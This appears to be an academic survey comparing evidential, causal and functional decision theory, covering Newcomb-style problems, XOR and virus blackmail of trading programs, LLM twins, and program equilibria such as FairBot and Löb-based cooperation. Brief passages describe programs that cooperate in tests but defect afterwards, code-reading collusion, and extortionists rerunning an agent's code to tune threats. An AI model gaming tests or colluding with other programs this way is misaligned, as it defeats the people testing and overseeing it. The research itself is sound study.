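She can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 not to see it. Suppose the forecast is always right. If the light is on, buying the box is a sure sign of the cheque and a gain of $3,000, while taking it for free is worth about $2,667 on average. If the light is off, buying means an average loss of $3,667, while taking it for free means a certain loss of $4,000. An EDT agent who looks will therefore buy the box either way and lose $2,000 on average. Knowing this, she pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

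Isaacs and Levinstein, citing Ahmed, object that the two agents don't face the same decision problem, because they have different beliefs about what they will do. This objection relies on the evidentialist's idea of a fair comparison. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* explores that idea through a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. For Erica, two people make the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. She then asks who would earn more on average if they repeated that choice many times. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, Erica expects $900,000 a round and Chloe expects $101,000.

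Chloe wants to compare a one-boxer and a two-boxer over a series of rounds with the same amount of money on offer, but this is hard to arrange. In the rounds that a two-boxer should expect, the million is there only 10% of the time. If a one-boxer played those rounds, the predictor would be wrong about her 90% of the time, so she would no longer be predictable. Similarly, a cooperator who faced the opponents that defectors usually get would not be playing against her twins.

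Chloe finally decides to measure how much money people's choices add to what was already there. By this measure, two-boxing adds $1,000 that one-boxing throws away. In another game, one envelope always holds $20, and the other holds $100 only if the predictor expects her to take the $20. By the same measure, Chloe must take the second envelope because she would "squander" more by taking the $20, even though the second envelope earns her only $10 on average. Erica isn't persuaded, and they part without agreeing.

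### The ostrich

Isaacs and Levinstein, by contrast, think the strongest argument against a decision theory is a case that makes its idea of a good choice look foolish, and they offer such a case against EDT. Lewis had said that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", meaning that its followers avoid bad news instead of bad outcomes.

In their case, kidnappers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will release their prisoner, John, unharmed. If it lands tails, they will torture him. Before he learns the result, he spends two rounds in a cell, and in each round a light flashes. If the coin landed heads, the light has a 90% chance of being green and a 10% chance of being red. If it landed tails, the probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light to flash red in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory. John is certain that he makes the same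 choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round he is in.

If John doesn't pay, the red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, this may be the second round, and he may have rigged the light himself. The light is then weaker evidence of tails, so his probability of torture is lower.

To get exact figures, Isaacs and Levinstein make one of the two flashes bright and the other dim, in random order. John then never has the same experience twice, which avoids a dispute about how people should reason when they don't know what time it is. Imagine 1,000 prisoners whose coins landed tails and 1,000 whose coins landed heads. If none of them pays, about 900 of the first group and 100 of the second see a dim red light, so someone who sees one has a 90% chance of being tortured. If they all pay, the rigged lights raise those numbers to about 945 and 145,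 and the chance falls to about 86.7%. An EDT agent who cares far more about avoiding torture than about a dollar or two will pay.

Under both CDT and FDT, John should keep his money, because neither his act nor his decision procedure affects the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein compare paying to buying an extra service from a company that warns customers of their migraines a day ahead. For an additional fee, the company will also send false warnings at random, which makes each warning less alarming but doesn't reduce the number of migraines. Under EDT, a customer should not pay this fee for future warnings, but if she has just received a warning, she would be glad to learn that she had already paid it. If John follows EDT, he pays now because paying is a sign that he paid before.

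John's case avoids several problems with earlier ones. Unlike Newcomb's problem, it separates EDT from FDT. Arntzenius (2008) described bets on which EDT agents lose money in the long run, but his case needs a predictor who forecasts whether people's bets will win. John only has to predict himself, as people do all the time. The tickle defence doesn't help him, because the correlation depends on what he chooses and not on a desire he could notice beforehand. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that requiring choices to be ratifiable would probably change EDT's verdict, but they distrust that requirement because it sometimes rules out every option.

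They think XOR blackmail also shows that EDT manages the news, but less clearly, because it needs an exotic predictor and the agent doesn't tamper with the signal herself. The two cases also differ when we count people. In XOR blackmail, payers do better among people who hold letters. But among prisoners who see red at least once, the kidnappers torture about 84% of both payers and non-payers. Prisoners who pay look better off only if we count red-light sightings instead of people, and they improve that figure by giving themselves more bad news.

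Isaacs and Levinstein therefore turn the riches argument against EDT. EDT recommends paying, even though everyone can see in advance that people who don't pay do better on average. This is a serious problem for evidentialists who defend one-boxing by pointing to one-boxers' winnings, but not for those who defend it only on the grounds that a choice should take all the evidence into account. Ahmed would call a theory ostrich-like only if it recommended changing one's beliefs directly, for example with a pill that makes everything seem fine. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT doesn't recommend such a pill, but they think its advice to John is just as clearly mistaken.

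### Which problems are fair?

Nobody thinks a theory has to win in every imaginable situation, since someone could pay people for following EDT, or for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare theories only on "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her actual or predicted behavior in the problem, not on the theory that leads to it. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor doesn't care why people take one box. They also say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

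XOR blackmail seems to meet this condition. Whether the house has termites doesn't depend on the homeowner's decision theory, and the predictor considers only whether she would pay. But "behaviour" has to include what people would do in situations that never arise, since a homeowner without termites may get no letter precisely because she would have refused to pay if she had received one.

The twin prisoner's dilemma is harder to classify. Its payoffs depend only on what the two players do, but each agent plays against its own twin, so changing the agent's theory also changes its opponent. Yudkowsky and Soares notice a similar difficulty in a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent. Fiona always loses, while Carl, their CDT agent, may win. They think it would be fairer for Carl to play against a copy of himself, but they have no general method for translating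 a problem from one agent to another. If using each agent's own copy makes a game fair, then the twin prisoner's dilemma is fair too. A causal theorist can still object that the cooperators had better opponents.

Schwarz asks what it means for an outcome to "depend" only on behaviour. If evidential dependence counts, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it doesn't, a causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. He grants that FDT agents do better in many fair problems on one reading, but he considers that reading "tailored to FDT". He also accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. He would rather test theories on a wide range of decision problems without asking how the agents got into them, and he thinks CDT usually wins that test. He admits he can't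 prove that his test is better.

### Testing theories like medicines

Greene has a more systematic account of what it means for a theory to succeed. He compares decision theorists to researchers who test a drug by changing one thing, holding everything unrelated constant, and measuring the result. Decision theorists run their experiments in the imagination and have to decide what to vary. If we vary the act and hold the prediction constant, two-boxing always earns $1,000 more. If we vary the theory that the agent follows, the prediction changes with it, and agents whose theory recommends taking one box earn far more. Greene calls a theory "success-first" if its justification is that people who follow it do well.

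Such an experiment must give the agents accurate beliefs and unlimited time to calculate, and it must not reward or punish them merely for holding a particular theory. The last requirement is his version of the fairness condition. He writes that we wouldn't conclude that a flu treatment was useless if somebody had poisoned all the patients who received it.

EDT falls short on Greene's test because its followers get rich in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem but not in the one with transparent boxes. Some older success-first theories also fall short. Edward McClennen's, for example, tells people to keep their resolutions, which doesn't help someone who first hears about the prediction after the predictor has made it. Greene thinks FDT may do better but doesn't endorse it.

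Because Greene measures what a theory causes, it matters when the agent adopts it. He begins the experiment when she could first do so. If the predictor made the forecast before she was born, her theory can't have affected it, and a test that varied the forecast would be testing whatever produced her. In XOR blackmail the timing makes no difference, since a theory that recommends refusing saves money whether she adopts it before or after the letter comes. But it matters a great deal for the twins, as it did for the program that could rewrite its own code. A cooperative theory does best if the program adopts it before someone copies it. If the program adopts it later, or if its twin came about independently, a theory that recommends defecting earns $1,000 more. Greene's test therefore supports cooperation only when the agent's theory helped shape her twin, while FDT recommends cooperation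 in either case.

### Imposing a theory on everyone

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, the statistician Arvid Sjölander (2026) complains that decision theorists often say one theory performs better than another without defining performance. He imagines a legislator who can change how a whole population makes decisions, perhaps through education. A theory's score is the average utility people would get if everyone followed it.

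Suppose that the agents have correct models of the world and that a theory affects their welfare only through the acts it recommends. Sjölander proves that CDT then scores at least as well as EDT. Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption, because the theory may also affect what the predictor expects. CDT scores higher than EDT there only if

Δ < x ÷ z,

where x is the small prize, z is the large one, and Δ is how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing when everyone follows CDT than when everyone follows EDT. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.1 percentage points. If the predictor relies on age, sex and education, which a new theory doesn't change, Δ is zero and CDT wins. If the predictor can detect the change, perhaps from brain activity, EDT wins. An accurate record isn't enough to tell us which is true, because a predictor could be reliable about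 people as they are now and fail once the legislator changed how they decide.

Sjölander mentions XOR blackmail but doesn't score it. In the example of the 1,000 homeowners, refusing to pay scores better whether or not the forecasts keep up with the change. With a perfect predictor whose forecasts do keep up, the average loss is $10,990 under EDT and $10,000 under CDT or FDT. If the forecasts didn't keep up, people who followed EDT would still give away $1,000 for every letter they received, and their houses would be no safer.

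If everybody has to follow the same theory, both twins follow it, so a theory that recommends cooperating scores $1,000,000 and one that recommends defecting scores $1,000. But a rule of always cooperating would score just as well among strangers whose choices are unrelated, and all three theories recommend that a selfish agent defect against such a stranger. A good score may therefore be a reason for a legislator to promote cooperation without being a reason for a selfish person to cooperate. Sjölander models only agents who act independently and leaves interactions between them for later work.

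### What would settle the question

Some of the disagreement is about facts we could check, such as whether a predictor's forecasts change when people adopt a new theory, whether payers and refusers have termites equally often, and whether a program adopted its theory before or after someone copied it. We could then work out how much each group wins.

Payoffs alone wouldn't settle which groups to compare. That would take an argument that doesn't already assume one of the theories. Such an argument might start from what we want a theory for. An engineer choosing a program before any letters go out has good reason to consider every house, and Schwarz agrees that it is sensible to ask which program to choose. A homeowner who has received a letter is asking a different question, and she may wonder why people who never got one should matter to her. Counting more homeowners won't answer her, because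 we first have to decide whether they matter.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, we must likewise decide whether to treat the other player's choice as part of the agent's circumstances, like the termites in XOR Blackmail, or as something that varies with her own choice. Cooperators earned their million if it varies with her choice, but were just lucky in their opponents if it is part of her circumstances.

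## When does one program's choice depend on another's?

Exact copies of a deterministic program make the same choice in the same situation, but most pairs of programs are less similar. Under FDT, it matters whether two programs compute the same function, while under EDT it matters whether one program's choice is evidence about the other's. Both theories have to deal with programs that are only partly alike. Similarity itself doesn't matter under CDT, but causal effects do, and a program can affect another program that reads its code.

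### From exact copies to similar models

Exact copies are rare even among large language models, the programs behind chatbots. To be exact copies, two agents would need the same underlying model, the same rounding of the model's numbers to save memory, the same surrounding software and the same instructions, according to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026).

Language models also usually pick each word at random, according to probabilities they compute for every possible next word. Two copies with the same prompt share these probabilities but make separate draws. Suppose each copy cooperates with probability p. With payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, each copy's expected payoff is 1 + p. On FDT's assumption that the shared program sets p for both copies, the best value of p is 1, at which both are certain to cooperate.

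The draws are independent, so an agent that knew p would learn nothing about its twin from its own draw. EDT would then recommend defecting, as it would against a stranger. EDT recommends cooperation only while the agent is unsure of p, because the agent's own leaning towards cooperation is then evidence that p is high.

Different prompts are a bigger problem for FDT because they give the shared function different inputs, which can produce different outputs. If the prompts differ only in calling one agent player 1 and the other player 2, each agent can choose a policy for both roles, such as cooperating as either player. But if one user has asked for a ruthless negotiator and the other for a generous one, the copies have much less reason to expect that they will make the same choice.

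Models from different developers don't share weights, the numbers set during training, but they have learned from much of the same text. Kundu and colleagues cite studies which found that such models produce similar creative work, make similar errors and are fooled by similar attacks. In the researchers' own tests, the models gave the same answer between 62% and 99% of the time on three of the four question sets. These figures are hard to interpret. Two models may agree about chemistry because both are right, which is little evidence that they would make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma.

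In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that merely statistical similarity of this kind gives an agent no reason to cooperate. He describes realistic versions of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on patterns in human behaviour and is right often enough for EDT to recommend one box. He thinks taking both boxes is clearly correct in these cases, and that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is correct for similar reasons. He also thinks that predicting a person almost perfectly would require simulating her thoughts, and then CDT would also recommend one box because she might be the simulation. But as we saw, that defence of CDT doesn't lead twins to cooperate if each cares only about themselves.

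### Two approximations of one theory

FDT's supporters want their agents to cooperate with near-copies as well as exact ones. Kollin argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* that they won't cooperate with near-copies. Real agents can't carry out FDT perfectly because the calculations are too long. They have to estimate expected utilities from samples and plan by rules of thumb, and agents from different developers will use different shortcuts.

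Kollin treats a decision procedure as a table that lists an act for every possible situation. Two approximations of FDT that differ in even one situation are different tables, so they get separate nodes in FDT's graph. When one agent intervenes on its own node, it doesn't change the other's. Defecting then gains 1 whatever the other agent does, just as in CDT's calculation, so both defect.

Agents that reason by conditional probability, as in updateless EDT, can still cooperate. Because both agents approximate the same ideal theory, an agent that finds itself cooperating has some evidence that the theory recommends cooperation, and therefore that the other agent will cooperate too. Suppose the agent initially thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either act, and that each approximation follows the recommendation 90% of the time, with independent errors. The two then match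 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, which is above EDT's threshold of 75% for payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1. If each were only 80% accurate, they would match 68% of the time and EDT would recommend defection.

The calculation works only if the agent doesn't know what the ideal theory recommends. If it knows that the theory recommends cooperating, it expects the other agent to cooperate 90% of the time whatever it does, and EDT recommends defecting. Kollin avoids this by assuming that nothing the agent knows removes the correlation. That is a substantial assumption, because a capable agent might well know what its own theory recommends in such a familiar problem.

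Kollin considers several defenses of FDT. One is that both agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in easy cases, such as a textbook prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it only in hard ones. But they would then have to divide easy cases from hard ones in exactly the same way, which is unlikely if one has more computing power, and important real situations are rarely easy cases. Another defense is that some way of approximating the theory might be so natural that both agents would adopt it. Kollin replies that FDT would need them to agree on every detail, whereas even rough agreement would help agents that use conditional probability. The agent with more computing power would also have to use a worse approximation than it could compute.

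An FDT agent could also assign some probability to the two approximations happening to be identical. Kollin thinks this probability is far too small to justify cooperating, since there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory. But the thresholds given earlier for pragmatic FDT imply that even a small probability can be enough when mutual cooperation is worth far more than mutual defection.

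A more ingenious proposal uses the agents' knowledge that they approximate the same ideal. Each agent could choose as if it were setting the ideal theory's output, which partly determines what the other does. Kollin objects that each agent would then see itself as the ideal agent and the other as an approximator. It would expect the other, which also sees itself as the ideal agent, to cooperate, and would defect to take advantage. Since both agents would reason this way, both would defect.

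Updateless EDT doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Kollin admits that agents with little computing power may overlook the correlation. He also admits that agents that start from different simple principles may end up barely correlated as they grow more sophisticated. These difficulties are at least as serious for FDT.

A commenter on the essay objects that Kollin takes the nodes too seriously. On this view, people add nodes to a causal model because they help work out what follows from a decision, and different agents may sensibly draw them differently. This seems right but incomplete. Kollin counts two agents as different if their tables differ in a single entry, but in Yudkowsky and Soares's formula the agent intervenes only on the function's output for its present input. Two calculators that give different square roots can still compute the same function for sums. Similarly, an FDT agent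 could ignore any differences between the players that don't affect the present game.

The case is harder when the approximations may differ in the game itself. FDT must then give partial weight to the connection between them, but it has no agreed method for doing so. The pragmatic version of FDT weights a match by its probability, but two noisy approximations can be closely related even if they are certain not to match exactly. Soares and Levinstein write that an FDT agent will cooperate with someone who runs "a close approximation" of its algorithm, but, as Kollin points out, they don't explain why a close approximation is enough.

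Kollin assumes that a reasonable theory should recommend cooperating with a similar opponent, and doesn't present any of this as a neutral test of the two theories. A supporter of FDT could instead accept that FDT agents will often defect against near-copies.

### How much likeness is enough

Kundu and colleagues propose a way to measure how similar players must be for them to cooperate. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. Kundu and colleagues instead assume that if one player switches, each of the others makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise keeps her strategy.

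They call the result a similarity equilibrium. In a two-player game that looks the same from both sides, suppose that both players follow strategy s. This is a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative strategy t,

payoff of s against s ≥ b × (payoff of t against t) + (1 − b) × (payoff of t against s).

When b is 0, this is the ordinary Nash condition. When b is 1, the players compare only outcomes in which they act alike, and they choose the best of these. With payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, the calculation for each starting point is:

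- **Both cooperate and get 2.** A player who switches to defecting expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3, or 3 − 2b. This is no better than 2 if b is at least one half.
- **Both defect and get 1.** A player who switches to cooperating expects b × 2 + (1 − b) × 0, or 2b. This is no better than 1 if b is at most one half.

Mutual cooperation is therefore the only similarity equilibrium when b is above one half, and mutual defection is the only one when b is below it. At exactly one half, both are equilibria, as is any shared probability of cooperating. This threshold falls as cooperation becomes more valuable; for example, it is 0.2 if mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and a lone defector gets 6.

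Suppose the other player copies the agent's choice with probability b, and otherwise does what it would have done anyway. Then b is the amount by which the agent's cooperation raises the probability that the other player cooperates. This is different from the match rate. Two programs that always cooperate, whoever they face, match 100% of the time, but b is 0 because neither would switch if the other did. If the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect when it isn't copying, it also matches the agent by luck in half of those cases, so the match rate is b + (1 − b)/2. A b of 50% gives a match rate of 75%, which is EDT's threshold for these payoffs.

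A figure such as "75% similar" is therefore ambiguous. In response to the first prompts Kundu and colleagues wrote, some models interpreted similarity as the chance that the two answers were correlated, and others as the chance that both came from the same probability distribution.

The main theorem limits how much players can lose when b is below 1. In a two-player game, a player's payoff in a similarity equilibrium is at most (1 − b) × R below her payoff in the best outcome where everyone acts alike, where R is the difference between her highest and lowest possible payoffs. If she switched to her strategy in that best outcome, the other player would switch too with probability b, and otherwise she would fall short of the best outcome's payoff by at most R. Since switching can't be profitable in an equilibrium, her equilibrium payoff must be at least the best outcome's payoff minus (1 −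 b) × R.

If payoffs range from 0 to 3 and b is 0.9, each player loses at most 0.3 and the pair loses at most 0.6. In the prisoner's dilemma, players lose nothing when b is 0.9, so the bound matters more in games with many possible strategies. The bound also weakens quickly as the number of players grows. With ten players and a b of 0.9 for every pair, all nine others make the same switch only 39% of the time, and each player could lose up to 61% of R under the bound.

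A similarity equilibrium may not exist. Kundu and colleagues construct a game similar to rock, paper, scissors in which each player gets 1 if their choices match, and otherwise the winner gets 2 and the loser loses 2. If both players make the same choice, either can switch to the one that beats it and expect 2 − b, which is more than 1 whenever b is below 1. Randomizing is also unstable, so the game has no similarity equilibrium.

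The concept also can't show that similarity should count. Kundu and colleagues say it seems to require some EDT-style reasoning, and they offer it mainly as a description of how language models reason.

### Programs that read each other's code

Programs can also cooperate in ways that a causal theorist can accept. Suppose that two people each submit a program to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and that each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. Moshe Tennenholtz, who studied this arrangement in 2004, called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither person could do better by submitting a different one. Others had described a suitable program in the 1980s, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot.

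If both people submit CliqueBot, the programs cooperate and each person gets 2. If one person submits anything else, she gets at most 1, because the other person's CliqueBot defects. Cooperation is therefore stable, even though the game is played only once and each person cares only about her own payoff.

But CliqueBot is fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that it will defect against a version of itself that has one extra comment in the code or is written in another programming language. Kollin's FDT agents have the same trouble with small differences.

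### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which bases its choice on what the other program will do instead of how that program's code is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. No program can exploit FairBot if its axioms allow it to prove only true statements.

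Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, none of them at first gave the right answer for a valid reason.

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let "provable" mean provable from the usual axioms of arithmetic, and let p be any statement about numbers or programs. By Löb's theorem, if we can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", we can also prove p. This is surprising because the quoted sentence seems to express only trust in proofs.

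Löb's argument uses a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians know how to construct in arithmetic. Call it L, and let it be the sentence "if L is provable, then p is true". Suppose that we have already proved that if p is provable, it is true. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that L is provable. Then the fact that L is provable is itself provable, since checking a proof is a mechanical matter.
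2. Combining L with the fact that L is provable gives a proof of p. So if L is provable, p is provable.
3. We have already proved that if p is provable, it is true. So if L is provable, p is true.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is L itself, so we have now proved L.
5. Since L is provable, step 3 gives us p.

Let p be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If p is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and p will be true. We can prove this implication from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, p is then provable, so the searches succeed and both FairBots cooperate. This argument holds even if the FairBots have different code, use different programming languages or, within limits, use different axioms.

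FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could safely have taken 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators. The second proof needs an extra axiom stating that the ordinary axioms are consistent. Without it, PrudentBot couldn't prove that FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation would fail against a program that always defects.

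Suppose a program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. When two of these default cooperators meet, both defect, by the same argument that shows two FairBots cooperate, with the two acts exchanged. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used this symmetry to settle an open question about what happens when a default cooperator meets a FairBot with the same limit on its search. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout both programs turns each into the other, so they must choose opposite acts. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and the default cooperator gets the worst payoff. Duclaux and colleagues checked the result with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

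### Limited time and simulation

Real computers can't search through proofs of unlimited length. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches that stop at a fixed number of characters, and showed that two FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough. The result also covers many pairs of programs with different code and different limits. Roughly, two such programs will cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, as long as both search far enough.

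The limits are a bigger problem for a program that has to prove that another program's search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues show that this proof can be too long to find within the same limit. In some matches, the outcome depends on an unsolved problem about how long these proofs must be.

It is also hard to prove much about what a large neural network will do. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if two programs simulate each other, neither simulation ever ends. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) solves this with a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent's play against it and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating further. The level above copies it, and so on up to the real programs, which both cooperate.

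Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The program runs a small risk of being exploited. If it cooperates without looking 5% of the time, an opponent that always defects gets 3 in those cases and 1 in the rest, or 1.1 on average. That is much less than the 2 the opponent could get by cooperating.

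Oesterheld's method doesn't generally work with three or more players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends the approach and shows that it can support a much wider range of outcomes if the programs share random numbers. The paper also proves that without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

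None of these methods guarantees cooperation, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. To see which outcome might prevail, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the more successful kinds became more common. Every population they started at random ended in full cooperation, though the result could differ with another set of programs.

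### Why these programs need neither EDT nor FDT

A causal theorist can consistently submit a FairBot, because the people choose their programs before the programs run, and each program reads the other's code. If one person replaces her FairBot with a program that defects, this causes the other person's FairBot to defect, and her payoff falls from 2 to 1. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium between people who are choosing programs. Each person is in much the same position as Soares and Fallenstein's self-modifying program at time 1, when its choice could still affect what its copy would do.

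Causal and evidential reasoning can still disagree about the programs while they are running. Critch imagines two FairBots on separate computers that print their answers at the same moment. Neither output affects the other, so by causal reasoning each FairBot would do better to print "defect". Critch calls this reasoning misplaced, because no program can defect against a FairBot that is cooperating with it. A causal theorist can reply that a FairBot has nothing left to decide by then. If it were free to reconsider after the other program had read its code, the other program could not have proved that it would cooperate.

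One program's choice can depend on another's even if neither sees the other's full code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) study programs that see only one number, which measures how different they are. In their main example, each program has a threshold and cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. Each program gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

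If both people set a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate and each person gets 3. If one of them lowers hers to 0.9 in order to defect more often, her program cooperates 80% of the time. But this also creates a gap of 0.1 between the two thresholds, so the other program cooperates only 90% of the time, and her average payoff falls to 2.9. Similarity matters to her here for purely causal reasons, because making her program less like the other one changes the input the other program receives.

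Suppose that each person can always swap her program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the other program. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the only stable outcomes, at least among people who don't choose their programs at random, are then those of the ordinary game. In a prisoner's dilemma, this means that both defect. Testing a program before the game doesn't prevent this if the program can tell the tests from the real game, because it can cooperate in the tests and defect afterwards.

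## How predictable programs can be exploited

Someone who can read a program's code may use it to cheat the program as well as to cooperate with it. An extortionist has to guess how a person will react, but he may be able to work out a program's reaction from its code. If the code is too complicated, he can run a copy of the program on the message he plans to send, and reword the message until the copy pays. He may not need a copy if the developer has published the program's decision rule.

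People are also predictable, but less so than programs. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) mentions an online program that plays rock, paper, scissors by predicting its human opponents' moves. By October 2020 it had played about 2.2 million rounds and had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. Someone can predict a deterministic program perfectly by running it, but to predict a person that well, they might have to copy her atom by atom.

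Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that exploitation gives people a motive to create Newcomblike problems. A causal theorist may not worry about losing out in Newcomb's problem, because nobody is likely to offer her the boxes. But if a predictor can make money from agents that follow a certain theory, he has a reason to look for them.

### The letter to the stock trader

The stock-trading program in Soares and Fallenstein's original version of XOR blackmail faces a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million to a scandal. The researcher who has its code asks for $100 million, under the same rule as in the termite letter. If the researcher's forecasts are perfect, the trader's expected losses before any letter arrives are:

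- Pay: 0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million = $100.2 million
- Refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

The researcher expects to collect the difference of $99.6 million from a trader that pays. As in the termite case, an EDT trader pays when the letter comes, while CDT and FDT traders refuse.

Such a large demand makes the scheme hard to carry out. The homeowner in the termite case would pay $1,000 even if the predictor were barely more accurate than a coin toss. The trader will pay $100 million only if it considers a scandal at least 67 percentage points more likely given that it refuses than given that it pays. Scandals are so rare that the forecasts have to be right about 99.8% of the time to produce that gap. If they were right 99% of the time, a trader that refused would face only a 28% chance of a scandal, and it would pay at most about $43 million.

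The trader also has to trust the sender. If it suspects that a swindler may be sending the same letter to everyone, it will pay $100 million only if it is about 99.8% sure that the sender is an honest, perfect predictor. A sensible extortionist would therefore ask for much less.

### A threat that payment can stop

Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar scheme, "Counterfactual Blackmail", that works against CDT. The researcher writes a computer virus that would crash the market and cost both the researcher and the trader at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the trader can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million in that time. The researcher dislikes risk, so they release the virus only if the trader is almost certain to pay.

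If the virus is out, a CDT trader pays, because paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million. An ordinary EDT trader pays for the same reason, since it already knows that the virus is out and that only payment will stop it. The researcher can foresee this, and so releases the virus.

An FDT trader chooses what its decision function should output when it learns of the virus. If the output is "pay", the researcher will release the virus and the trader will lose $100 million. If the output is "refuse", the researcher won't release it and the trader will lose nothing. The trader therefore refuses, as would one using an updateless version of CDT or EDT.

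Unlike the XOR letter, the virus is a real threat. Paying to stop it prevents a loss of $150 million, while paying the letter-writer has no effect on the scandal, so CDT gives different advice in the two cases. The researcher releases the virus only because the trader seems likely to pay. A trader known to refuse would never face the virus, but it would still have the same 0.4% chance of a scandal as a trader that pays.

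FDT's advice is also harder to follow here, because refusing after the virus has been released costs the trader an extra $50 million, whereas refusing the letter costs nothing even after it arrives. Critics such as Schwarz think an agent that is already under threat should pay.

In "Mechanical Blackmail", Yudkowsky and Soares's smaller version of the case, a blackmailer has a program that will publish information damaging to both her and her victim, at a cost of $1,000,000 each. The victim can stop the program by paying $1,000. Suppose the blackmailer always threatens an agent who would pay, and mistakes an agent who would refuse for one who would pay 0.09% of the time. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses, even after the agent has received the threat and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the error rate were 0.11%, the policy would cost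 $1,100 on average and the agent would pay.

FDT therefore offers less protection against a small demand backed by a large threat. By the same calculation, an FDT trader would pay $100 million to stop the virus only if the researcher attacked refusers at least two-thirds as often as payers.

A CDT trader that foresees the blackmail would commit to refusing if it could do so before the researcher obtained its code. In Soares and Fallenstein's "Retro Blackmail", it can't, because the researcher already has its original code. The trader can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, and the researcher will try to predict from the original code whether it will.

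The trader reasons causally, so it concludes that rewriting itself cannot affect what the researcher infers from the old code. If the virus is coming anyway, a trader that has made itself unable to pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. The trader therefore leaves its code alone, and may even pay up to $49 million to stop someone else from making the change. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

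### Two boxes for sale

In these cases, CDT agents lose money only because someone threatens them, but Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an offer that a CDT agent could turn down. A seller has two closed boxes priced at $1 each, and the buyer may purchase one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not purchase. The buyer and seller both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time.

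A CDT buyer starts from his current beliefs about what the seller predicted. Let p₀ be his probability that she predicted no purchase, p₁ that she predicted he would buy the first box, and p₂ that she predicted he would buy the second. These add up to 1. The chances that the boxes contain money are:

- First box: p₀ + p₂
- Second box: p₀ + p₁

These chances add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a chance of one half or more. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, and his choice can't change what is in it. He therefore expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying it.

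But whichever box he buys contains money only if the seller was wrong, so he loses an average of $0.25 (0.25 × $3 − $1). He will agree with this calculation as soon as he has paid, because his purchase is evidence about her prediction. An EDT buyer considers that evidence beforehand and buys nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer think FDT recommends the same.

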